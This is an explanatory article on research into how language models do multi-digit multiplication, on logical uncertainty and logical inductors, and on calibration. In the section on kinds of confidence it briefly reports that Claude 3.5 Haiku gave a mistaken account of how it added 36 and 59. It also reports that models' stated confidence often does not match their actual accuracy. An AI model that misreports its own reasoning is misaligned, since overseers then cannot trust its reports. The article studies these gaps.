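Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models find the first digit by rounding the factors. If the rounded factors are 600 and 400, the product is 240,000, so a model that has learned that 6 × 4 is 24 can get the first digit, 2. This fits the evidence that models' vectors contain the rough size of numbers, though the researchers didn't look for rounding inside the models.

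Errors in the last digit are harder to explain, because the last digit of a product doesn't depend on the other digits of the answer. A mistake in the middle shouldn't affect it, despite the common argument that errors build up because each new digit a model writes depends on the text so far. Gambardella and colleagues suggest, as a possibility for later research, that a model's internal state differs after correct and incorrect text, and that an incorrect digit may make further errors more likely.

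A simpler explanation may be that a model writing from left to right fails to identify which digit is last, and so can't apply the rule for that digit. The product of two three-digit numbers can have five or six digits. In the prompt for 592 × 392, which has a six-digit product, both worked examples had five-digit answers, and the most common output in sixth place was the marker that ends the text. At least part of the failure therefore came from getting the length of the answer wrong. The results for five-digit numbers also fit this explanation. All three models got the last digit right less than 27 per cent of the time, the score a model would get on random products by always writing 0 there. Correct earlier digits may help because they show how much of the answer has been written.

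Monte Carlo dropout is meant for models trained with dropout. Gambardella and colleagues couldn't confirm that Llama 2 or Mistral had been, but inferred it because both still produced sensible text with some units switched off. Ten problems of each size is also a small sample. Even so, Deng and colleagues' models got the last digit right more than 95 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, so the earlier weakness was not a fixed limit of this kind of model.

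### Wrong products of about the right size

In October 2026, *Close enough?* examined the wrong answers themselves. It tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from single digits up to three-digit by four-digit numbers. The set included every product of numbers with one or two digits and a random sample of the larger ones.

When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1 per cent on average. We would expect this if most of the errors were to the right of the first two digits. In 233,856, for example, changing the hundreds digit changes the value by at most 0.34 per cent, and changing the thousands digit changes it by at most 2.6 per cent.

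The wrong digits also followed a pattern. Among 3,542 wrong tens digits from Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7 per cent were odd when the right digit was odd or even when it was even. Random errors would match in about 44 per cent of cases, because only four of the nine wrong digits have the same parity as the right one. The other models showed the effect less or not at all:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
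|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

The effect also appeared on hard problems. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5 per cent of products of two three-digit numbers right, but its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity 91 per cent of the time. Its wrong units digits had the right parity 89.8 per cent of the time, which is less impressive because chance alone would give 79.1 per cent. Three quarters of all products are even, and the model tends to write even digits in the units column.

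The researchers suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, which fits the waves of period 2 that others have found in models' vectors. But those waves encode only the parity of the last digit, whereas the parity of the tens digit depends on the product's remainder after dividing by 20. A product with a remainder of 12, for example, must end in 12, 32, 52, 72 or 92, so its tens digit is odd. To find this remainder, a model needs only the remainders of the two operands after dividing by 20, while the exact tens digit requires the last two digits of each. A model could therefore determine that a tens digit is odd without determining which odd digit it is. It might do this with a wave of period 20, or with a separate representation of each digit like the one Levy and Geva describe.

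Nobody has yet tested this in Qwen. *Close enough?* is a short preprint that examines only the models' answers, and the strong effect appeared in just one model. Gemma and Llama may have been too inaccurate to show it, or they may multiply in a different way. Putting spaces between Llama's digits, to give it one token per digit like Qwen, didn't produce the effect. The smaller Qwen3.5 model showed a weaker effect but got more products right, so tracking parity doesn't by itself make a model accurate.

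The paper also found that the noise model of carry errors, which fits long additions well, doesn't fit multiplication, at least for Qwen3.5-2B on products of two-digit numbers. The best fit had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line at their average. Errors were spread across all values of the carry potential instead of gathering near whole numbers.

Large carries may be one reason. When a model adds three numbers, the carry potential is always below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. A small percentage error in a quantity that large could change the carry by 1 or more wherever the quantity lies between two whole numbers. Alternatively, the model may not use column totals at all. Carries still matter in some way, since products without any were easier in almost every size group. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 per cent of the wrong digits were off by 1,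 as in addition, but these figures are based on less data because only the largest products have digits there.

### A network that learned the middle digits

The failures so far don't show whether a transformer can't calculate the middle digits or just doesn't learn to. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) compared two networks of the same design, only one of which succeeded. Each had two layers with four attention heads per layer and learned from 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. Both read and wrote numbers with the ones digit first.

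The first network was trained only on the problems and their answers. It got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole products. Making it much larger, with twelve layers and eight heads per layer, didn't help.

The second network learned by a method called implicit chain-of-thought. At first, its training examples included the written working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360, with a running sum of 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer were left. The network then had to do all the steps internally. It got 100 per cent of the test products right without any written working.

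To find how the two networks differed, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and recorded which output digits' logits changed. In the successful network, each output digit's logits changed with every input digit that should affect it. In the other network, the middle digits' logits didn't change with some of the earlier input digits that determine the correct answer.

The researchers then looked for the running total of each column, which they write as

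*ĉₖ* = *sₖ* + *rₖ*₋₁

where *sₖ* is the column total and *rₖ*₋₁ is the carry from the column to its right. In the hundreds column of 348 × 672, this is 82 + 6, or 88. The running total contains everything a network needs at that point, because its last digit is the output digit and the rest is the carry. Linear probes could read it from the successful network much more accurately than from the other one.

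The successful network builds the running total in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head attends to one digit from each number, and the network stores information about that pair at the current token position, with different pairs at different positions. In the second layer, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed to compute the next output digit.

The hundreds digit depends on six pairs of digits, three whose products fall in its column and three whose products determine its carry. Two heads in the second layer attend to six positions, where the first layer has stored five of these pairs. The sixth is the pair of last digits, which has little effect on the hundreds digit, and Bai and colleagues aren't sure how the network obtains it. The attention patterns for the other output digits have a similar branching structure.

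An attention head stores a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. The possible sums form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster has ten points, one for each value of the second. A point's location therefore identifies the pair. Attention only adds vectors, so another part of the network still has to turn 4 and 7 into 28.

The digits also form two pentagons in the successful network's final layer, with the five odd digits directly above the five even ones. This arrangement corresponds to waves of period 2 and 5, short periods that also appear in large language models. The unsuccessful network has no obvious arrangement of this kind.

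Bai and colleagues also recorded the order in which the networks learned the digits. The unsuccessful network quickly learned the units, tens and first digits, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between, even though they were the only remaining source of error and training kept adjusting the weights to reduce it. The researchers think the network was stuck in a local optimum, where every small change to the weights makes the predictions worse even though a much better solution exists. Rules that use only some of the input digits predict poorly, which would help to explain this. In two-digit multiplication, using three input digits instead of two improves accuracy on the tens digit by just a few percentage points, so a network gets little guidance towards using all four.

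If this diagnosis is right, a hint about the running total should be enough to get the network out. The researchers added a second goal to its training:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average squared error in the running totals

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The network also had to estimate the running total at every output digit from the output of two attention heads. With this change, a two-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy without training on any written working. It again learned the digits from the ends inwards, so an early U-shape doesn't mean that a network will keep relying on shortcuts.

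The experiment shows that a very small transformer can calculate all eight digits of such a product within its layers. The failure came from training on answers alone. But both remedies supplied information about intermediate results, and the one based on running totals works only for multiplication. Size may help more than the twelve-layer network suggests, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a fine-tuned model with two billion weights reached 95 per cent. These networks also wrote the lowest digit first, which is easier than the usual order.

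Adding up the products may be a separate difficulty from finding them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with about 10.6 million weights that wrote out the small products of a multiplication correctly, including their zeros. It then had to add as many as nine of them in a single step and usually failed, though it could add two numbers almost perfectly. For 983 × 43, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269.

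Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disagrees that multiplication is hard because each digit depends on distant ones. Wei argues that this dependence comes from writing the numbers in a line and having a network process them in a fixed number of steps. When people multiply on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits and a carry.

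To show this, he arranged the products of binary digits in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. Repeating the update moves the products into the right columns and passes the carries along. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the network made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 digits. A transformer given the same grid learned to do a single update perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the update on larger grids.

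This supports the idea that the steps of multiplication are simple, but Wei's network had a lot of help. The grid already contained all the small products, which in binary are only 0 or 1, and the training data showed the correct result of every update. The network could also run more updates for longer numbers, from 18 for 16 binary digits to 4,106 for 4,096 binary digits. A language model uses the same number of layers for each token, however long the numbers are, so it can take extra steps before giving the first digit of its answer only by writing out its working.

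## What should a reasoner believe when it knows part of an answer?

Suppose a model has worked out that 348 × 672 begins with 23 and ends in 6, but not the three digits in between. To write the answer, it must give a probability to every digit that could come next. Only one answer is possible, so it isn't obvious what would make some of these probabilities better than others. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a statement when the reasoner already knows enough to settle it but hasn't worked it out.

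### Why ordinary probability theory doesn't help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem using the example of a computer running a program you know. You might be unsure of its output because its input depended on a coin toss you didn't see, or because you haven't worked out what the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking harder can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty.

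Probability theory can describe uncertainty about a coin toss, but it has trouble with uncertainty about a digit that hasn't been worked out yet. One of its rules is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. The statement "348 × 672 = 233,856" follows from the rules of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the product as of 1 + 1 = 2, and must give every other answer a probability of 0, even before finishing the multiplication.

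People usually defend the rule with a betting argument. Someone whose credence in 233,856 is 0.001 would sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $1,000 if that is the answer. Since it is the answer, they are certain to lose $999, so their credence looks irrational. But the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that by this standard, a person asked to bet on a remote digit of π has to compute it first, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

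Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, took up Savage's puzzle and proposed a weaker standard, under which something counts as possible for a person until that person knows it to be false. A person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing everything that follows from them. The ticket seller can't foresee the loss, because for all they know the answer is one of 999 other numbers. It would still be irrational for them to have a credence of 0.002 in each of the 1,000 candidates, because they would then pay $2,000 for a full set of tickets that can only return $1,000, and they can see that this is a bad deal without working out the answer.

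Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) takes a similar approach, requiring credences to be consistent only within the limited set of sentences the reasoner is considering. Both replies allow credences between 0 and 1 but give little guidance on which to choose. A reasoner could satisfy Hacking's standard while giving 0.9 to 233,006 for no reason and sharing the other 0.1 among the remaining candidates.

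### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues rule out arbitrary credences like this one, at least in the long run. They treat each credence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and traders buy and sell shares before the proofs arrive. Each trader follows a strategy computable in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The researchers found an algorithm that produces such prices.

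Many sensible properties follow from this one condition. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and each output is priced at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.50 and pay out only $1. If such chances kept coming up, the trader could make unlimited profits, so the prices must eventually add up to about $1, even for outputs that nobody has had time to compute.

The most important result for arithmetic concerns sequences that look random to the reasoner. Take the statements "this digit of π is a 7" for digits further and further along. Each is true or false, but a reasoner without time to compute the digits may be unable to tell which. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the fraction of true statements tends to *p* in every subsequence that an efficient method could pick out, even a method that uses the market's own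 prices. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for such a sequence approach *p*. Assuming there is no shortcut to the digits of π, the prices of these statements approach 10 cents. If the price kept returning to 20 cents, a trader could sell each time and make about 10 cents per share on average.

Whether a sequence looks random depends on the reasoner's abilities. A faster reasoner might find a pattern in the same digits and should then have different credences.

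Calibration is a less reliable sign of good reasoning than it seems. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where an unpredictable digit of π determines whether a whole group is true or false. The best a reasoner can do is give each statement a credence of 50 per cent, yet at most points in the sequence the great majority of statements so far will have turned out the same way, so the reasoner looks miscalibrated. A reasoner can also make its calibration look better than it is. If only 70 per cent of the statements it gives 80 per cent are true, it can raise that figure by also giving 80 per cent to some statements it is sure are true. The researchers therefore also prove a stronger property, that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in the credences, provided the frequency of true statements approaches a limit.

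These guarantees hold only eventually, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long that takes. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the theory can't rule out 0.9 as today's price for 233,006. The researchers call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". But their result suggests that, for a single sum, a reasoner's probabilities should match the frequencies among all the cases it can't tell apart.

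### The credences for 23???6

The calculation below applies this standard to one product. It is an illustration based on simple counting, not a published finding. It assumes that the reasoner knows nothing about the middle digits beyond what is stated, and that their values are spread evenly among the products it cannot tell apart.

Suppose the reasoner knows only that the answer has the form 23???6. There are 1,000 candidates, from 230,006 to 239,996, and it should have a credence of 0.001 in each. One tenth of them have a 3 in the thousands place, so its credence in that digit should be 0.1. The same is true for every digit in each of the three unknown places.

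Now suppose it also works out the product's remainder after dividing by 9. A number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 348 add up to 15, as do those of 672, so both numbers leave a remainder of 6. Since 6 × 6 is 36, a multiple of 9, the product must also be a multiple of 9. The three known digits add up to 11, so the missing ones must add up to 7, 16 or 25. There are 36, 69 and 6 ways to do this respectively, which makes 111 candidates.

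| | With 23???6 only | With the remainder as well |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 111 |
| Credence in 233,856 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Credence in the right thousands digit, 3 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Credence in the right hundreds digit, 8 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Credence in the right tens digit, 5 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

The remainder rules out eight ninths of the candidates but gives almost no information about any single digit, because the other two digits can nearly always make up the required sum. In each gap, every digit appears in eleven of the remaining candidates, except 7, which appears in twelve. The reasoner's credence in the right answer therefore rises ninefold, while its credence in each of the right digits falls slightly. Testing the digits separately would miss the improvement.

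### Digits written in sequence

A model that writes one digit at a time gives each digit a probability that depends on the digits already written. Its credence in the whole answer is the product of these probabilities. After the initial 23, they should be as follows:

| Next digit | With 23???6 only | With the remainder as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 8, after 233 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 5, after 2338 | 0.1 | 1 |
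| 6, after 23385 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The remainder helps only with the last missing digit, where only one digit gives the right total. A good reasoner could therefore look completely uncertain about two digits in a row and then be certain of the next.

That certainty is conditional on the earlier digits. Suppose the model draws its digits at random and writes 7 and 1 in the first two gaps. The only six-digit multiple of 9 that begins with 2371 and ends in 6 is 237,186, so the model gives 8 a probability of 1 for the next digit. The correct tens digit is 5, but the model isn't overconfident, because no other digit fits the ones it has already written. A high probability for one digit late in an answer is therefore no evidence that the answer is right.

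A token's probability also depends on how many digits it contains. A model with three-digit tokens would write this answer as 233 and 856. If it knows only 23???6, it should give the first token a probability of 0.1, because one digit is unknown, and the second 0.01, because two are. It knows as much about the second token's digits as a model with one-digit tokens that gives each of the two unknown digits 0.1.

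### The presumption of independence

Multiplying 0.1 by itself three times is the natural way to reach 0.001, but it assumes that the three missing digits have nothing to do with one another. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, argue that this is a reasonable default for deductive guesses in general. If a reasoner has estimates for two quantities and knows of no connection between them, its estimate for their product should be

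estimate of *XY* = estimate of *X* × estimate of *Y*

The reasoner should stop multiplying its separate credences for the three digits if it notices a connection between the digits, such as the answer's remainder after dividing by 9. If it kept multiplying them, it would still give 233,856 a credence of about 0.001 instead of 0.009, and would leave most of its credence on the 889 candidates it could have ruled out.

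Christiano and colleagues illustrate the same mistake with a small logic circuit that has three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. If each intermediate value has a probability of 3/8 and the two are independent, the output is 1 with probability

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47 per cent

The true figure is 25 per cent. The two intermediate values share an input, so they tend to be 0 or 1 together.

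The researchers want a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list properties it should have, such as giving the same estimate however often someone repeats an argument and accepting anything that has a proof. They knew of no procedure with every property on their list. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a 2024 follow-up, adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

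A valid argument doesn't have to improve the estimate, because even a perfect reasoner can be unlucky. The remainder, for example, is accurate information, yet it lowers the credence in all three correct digits.

### Why training favours these credences

Developers don't tell a language model what its credences should be, but they do train it to reduce its log loss. For each token of the training text, this is

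loss = −ln(probability that the model gave to the token)

A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

Suppose that a model's internal features are the same for a large group of products, because all it has computed about each is the first two digits and the last. It then has to give the same probabilities for the next digit in every case. If digit *i* is right in a fraction *fᵢ* of the group and the model gives it a probability of *qᵢ*, the average loss is

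−(*f*₀ ln *q*₀ + *f*₁ ln *q*₁ + … + *f*₉ ln *q*₉)

This is lowest when every *qᵢ* equals *fᵢ*. If all ten digits are equally common, favouring one of them makes the loss worse:

| Probability of the favoured digit | Probability of each other digit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 4.06 |

The loss therefore pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the answers among the cases that its features don't distinguish. The market in mathematical statements rewards the same probabilities. The model can lower its loss further only by computing more about the product.

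The argument so far assumes that training finds the best possible probabilities. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out that real networks can represent only some predictors, probably not including the perfect one, and show that a weaker condition is enough. A predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth correction to its finished probabilities, such as turning every 0.7 into 0.6, would reduce the loss much.

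*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this to whole answers from language models. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence to 60 per cent whenever it is at 70, and the researchers argue that training should find such "easy wins". But the gain can be small. If each question has only two possible answers, the correction lowers the average loss from about 0.70 to 0.67, so training might be slow to remove a modest bias.

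A longer answer makes the correction harder. To become less confident in 233,856 as a whole, a model has to change the probabilities of particular digits, starting with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration only when the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each kind of answer, though it needn't know which answer is right. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when it has no such correction left to make, but they only assume that ordinary training gets it to that point. Their argument doesn't cover models trained further by reinforcement learning, which optimizes something other than log loss.

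*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) uses another test for whole outputs, comparing a model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about the text it generates, with its log loss on real text. For a middle digit, a model that gives each digit a probability of 0.1 scores 2.30 on both. One that gives 0.9 to an arbitrary digit has an entropy of only 0.54 but a loss of 4.06, so it is far more confident than it should be.

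### What log loss leaves open

The probabilities a model gives to all the possible next tokens add up to 1, so they are consistent within a single prompt. Training doesn't directly enforce consistency between prompts, because the log loss on one text doesn't depend on what the model would predict in another.

For example, a model might compute more features for "348 × 672 =" than for "672 × 348 =", perhaps because larger numbers more often come second in its training text. It could then assign the tens digit 5 a credence of 0.6 in the first form and 0.1 in the second, and be well calibrated on each form separately. If these credences were prices for a contract that pays $1 if the digit is 5, a trader could buy at 10 cents, sell at 60 and keep 50 cents whatever the digit is. A logical inductor has to remove such gaps eventually if an efficient trader can find them. Training indirectly pushes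 a language model to remove them too, because using the better features for both forms would lower its loss, but the model may never learn to do this.

Training also makes a model well calibrated only on inputs like those in the training data. A model that multiplies two-digit numbers without computing whether they are odd or even might always assign a 27 per cent probability to a final 0, which is its frequency across all such products. The model would be well calibrated on a random sample but badly wrong on a test with only odd operands, because the product of two odd numbers never ends in 0. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration on a particular set of questions only if similar questions make up a reasonable share of the training data.

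### When two heuristics repeat the same evidence

The partial rules in a bag of heuristics add to the logits, which multiplies the odds. A neuron that raises one answer's logit by 1.39 relative to another's makes the odds of the first answer over the second four times as high, and two such neurons make them 16 times as high.

Bayes' theorem tells a reasoner to multiply in just this way when two pieces of evidence are independent. If one piece merely repeats the other, the second should change nothing. Suppose that two candidates remain, both equally likely, and that two heuristics each favour the right one 80 per cent of the time:

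| | Both favour the right answer | Both favour the wrong answer | Correct odds when they agree | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent heuristics | 64% | 4% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The second repeats the first | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A model that adds 1.39 to the logit for each heuristic reaches 94 per cent confidence with two heuristics, even if the second is only a copy of the first. In that case it is right 80 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident by 14 points. With five copies of one heuristic, it would be 99.9 per cent confident and still right only 80 per cent of the time. A plain sum of logits therefore fails Christiano and colleagues' requirement that repeating an argument should make no difference.

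Applying this to heuristic neurons is an inference from how logits add up, not a published finding. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results from 150 to 180 and a neuron for a 1 in the hundreds place may both depend on the same rough estimate of the result's size, so if that estimate is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. The rules for even results and for a remainder of 3 after dividing by 5 give separate information, because a fifth of even numbers leave that remainder, just as a fifth of all numbers do. But both rules could still give wrong results if the model misread one operand.

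Training works against double counting, because it adjusts all the neurons jointly. If two neurons always fired together, the model could lower its loss by halving what each contributes. Heuristics that overlap on only some sums are harder to correct for. Suppose that the two heuristics in the table are independent on half of the sums and identical on the other half, and that nothing in the model distinguishes the two halves. The heuristics agree on the right answer 72 per cent of the time and on the wrong one 12 per cent of the time, so when they agree the best odds are 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. A model that gives these odds is calibrated overall, but it is 6 points overconfident where the heuristics overlap and 8 points underconfident where they don't. On a new set of sums where they always overlap, only the overconfidence would remain. A later layer could correct for the overlap if it had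 a feature that shows when the overlap occurs.

### Statements that nobody can check

Anyone can check a credence about 348 × 672 in a minute and compare it with hundreds of thousands of similar products. Neither check is possible for an unproven conjecture, but the same reasoning gives a starting point. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A random number up to *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. Christiano and colleagues show that if "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² such pairs up to *N*. That number grows without limit as *N* increases, so the estimated probability of the conjecture is 1.

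That figure covers only the chance that the primes happen to fall in an unusual way, not the risk that someone finds a connection that overturns the estimate. For example, the same method predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1 if we overlook the fact that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

A less obvious case is the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. The method predicts a few widely spaced solutions in positive whole numbers and gives a probability of 1 that at least one exists. A search up to a million finds none, which by this estimate should happen only about 5 per cent of the time. But any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula. There are no small solutions, so there are none at all, and the probability that one exists falls from 1 to 0.

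A logical inductor would not automatically accept the argument about twin primes, but Christiano and colleagues expect it to learn to trust such arguments if they kept leading to good predictions. A reasoner can therefore base its credence in a conjecture partly on how often similar arguments have been right before. How similar an argument has to be is partly a matter of judgement, and MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, accepts that fair bets on unproven statements would remain somewhat subjective. Some statements may have no proof or disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a logical inductor can still give them probabilities above 0, but these only have to be consistent with its other probabilities, because no proof will settle the bet.

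## Do models' probabilities match what they know?

A model that has computed only that 348 × 672 has the form 23???6 should give each possible digit a probability of about 0.1 in each unknown position. It is hard to say whether real models do this, partly because a model's "confidence" can mean four different things, which can give different results.

### Four kinds of confidence

Suppose that a model with one-digit tokens answers 233,856. A researcher might then find the following (the figures are invented):

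| Kind of confidence | How to measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each digit | Convert the logits at each step into probabilities | 0.99, 0.90, 0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 0.98 |
| Probability of the whole answer | Multiply the probabilities of the digits | 0.05 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | "95%" |
| What a probe can read | Train a classifier on the activations from other sums, then apply it to this one | The thousands digit is 3, with a probability of 0.90 |

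The first kind determines the second, apart from the small chance that the model doesn't stop after six digits. If a company doesn't reveal a model's logits, a researcher can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer comes up.

A model generates a stated confidence such as "95%" in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces the figure to match the 0.05. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59. A probe's result is a third kind of measure, because the probe learns from correct answers that a researcher supplies.

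### Comparing confidence with results

To test calibration, researchers sort answers by confidence, divide them into groups and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 300 sums:

| Group | Average confidence | Answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 least confident | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
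| 100 in the middle | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 100 most confident | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

The average gap, called the calibration error, is about 11 points. A model could bring it down to zero by giving every answer a confidence of 52 per cent, which is the overall share of right answers, but that would be no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. For this reason, many studies also report the Brier score, which is the average of

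(confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If every answer in a group has the group's average confidence, the model in the table scores 0.235, while the model that always gives 52 per cent scores 0.249. The first model is less well calibrated, but it gets the better Brier score because its confidence carries some information.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

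In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) compared several kinds of confidence on arithmetic. They wrote 21 types of question, from addition to finding remainders, and divided most of them by the length and format of the numbers. The version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights had to answer these questions directly.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence after each answer. For each kind of addition, subtraction or similar question, they measured how many of 100 examples GPT-3 got right. If it got 59 per cent right, they trained it to write "59%" after every answer to that kind of question, whether or not the answer was correct. These labels are crude. The same method would give 10 × 10 = 100 a low confidence because GPT-3 does badly on most two-digit multiplications.

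The researchers tested the result on two other sets of questions. One involved multiplication, division and related tasks, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. They compared stated confidence with three alternatives:

| | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration error | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration error |
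|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after fine-tuning | 0.155 | 19.0 points | 0.220 | 16.4 points |
| Probability of the answer itself | 0.104 | 9.4 points | 0.374 | 33.7 points |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, with fine-tuning | 0.117 | 7.1 points | 0.337 | 38.4 points |
| The same confidence every time | 0.153 | 8.5 points | 0.341 | 31.1 points |

On multiplication and division, the normalised probability GPT-3 assigned to its answer had the best Brier score, although this method needed no extra training. Stated confidence did no better than giving the same figure every time. So GPT-3's token probabilities contained useful information about whether these answers were correct, some of which was missing from its stated confidence.

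The order was reversed on questions with several right answers. If a model is asked to name a prime and divides its probability among many of them, it can give 7 a low probability as an answer and still give a high probability to the claim that 7 is prime. This is rarely a problem for a sum, which has only one right answer, although a model could still divide its probability between two ways of writing it, such as "233856" and "233,856".

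GPT-3's stated confidence predicted its accuracy on multiplication and division better than a formula that Lin and colleagues fitted using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The formula's Brier score was 0.177, compared with 0.127 for stated confidence in that experiment (lower is better). This suggests that GPT-3 had not just learned to state less confidence when the numbers were longer. GPT-3 was also nearly as well calibrated with 50 examples in its prompt as it was after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that it already had internal features related to its own accuracy, and that the examples taught it to report them.

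### Asking a model to judge its answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. They had each model answer questions on arithmetic, trivia, code and other subjects, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. They took the probability of "True" as the model's confidence.

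Without examples in the prompt, the probability of "True" was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 per cent, but with 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated. On short questions, including arithmetic, showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped. This makes sense for a model that knows only part of a product. If it doesn't know the middle digits, they will probably change from one attempt to the next, and the prompt will show that its answers differ.

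In a second experiment, the researchers trained the largest model to predict, before it gave any answer, how likely it was to be right. They had it attempt each training question 30 times and used the share of correct attempts as the target. One version learned only from trivia questions, and another also learned from arithmetic, code and story completion. The results on arithmetic were:

| Training questions | Ranking score | Brier score |
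|---|---|---|
| Trivia only | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| All four subjects | 0.987 | 0.042 |

The ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher prediction than one it usually gets wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5. After training on trivia alone, the model could already separate most of the sums it could do from those it couldn't. But its probabilities were poor, with a Brier score not far below the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50 per cent. Kadavath and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar subjects were mostly too low.

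A model may not need much self-knowledge to get a high ranking score on a mixed set of arithmetic problems, since short additions are easier than long multiplications for almost any model. Predicting which of two multiplications with equally long numbers it will get wrong would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge.

### The effect of further training

Developers usually train a language model further before they release it. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for replies that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for calibration doesn't cover this kind of training.

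Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF looked badly calibrated, but dividing all their logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 95 per cent, this lowers it to 76 per cent. The order of the options stays the same, so RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. The researchers didn't report this test for arithmetic, where a single adjustment might work less well. If a model were overconfident only about middle digits, dividing every logit by the same number would also make it less sure of the first and last digits, which it gets right.

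More recent studies suggest that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities, although they didn't test arithmetic in particular. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion weights state close to the maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

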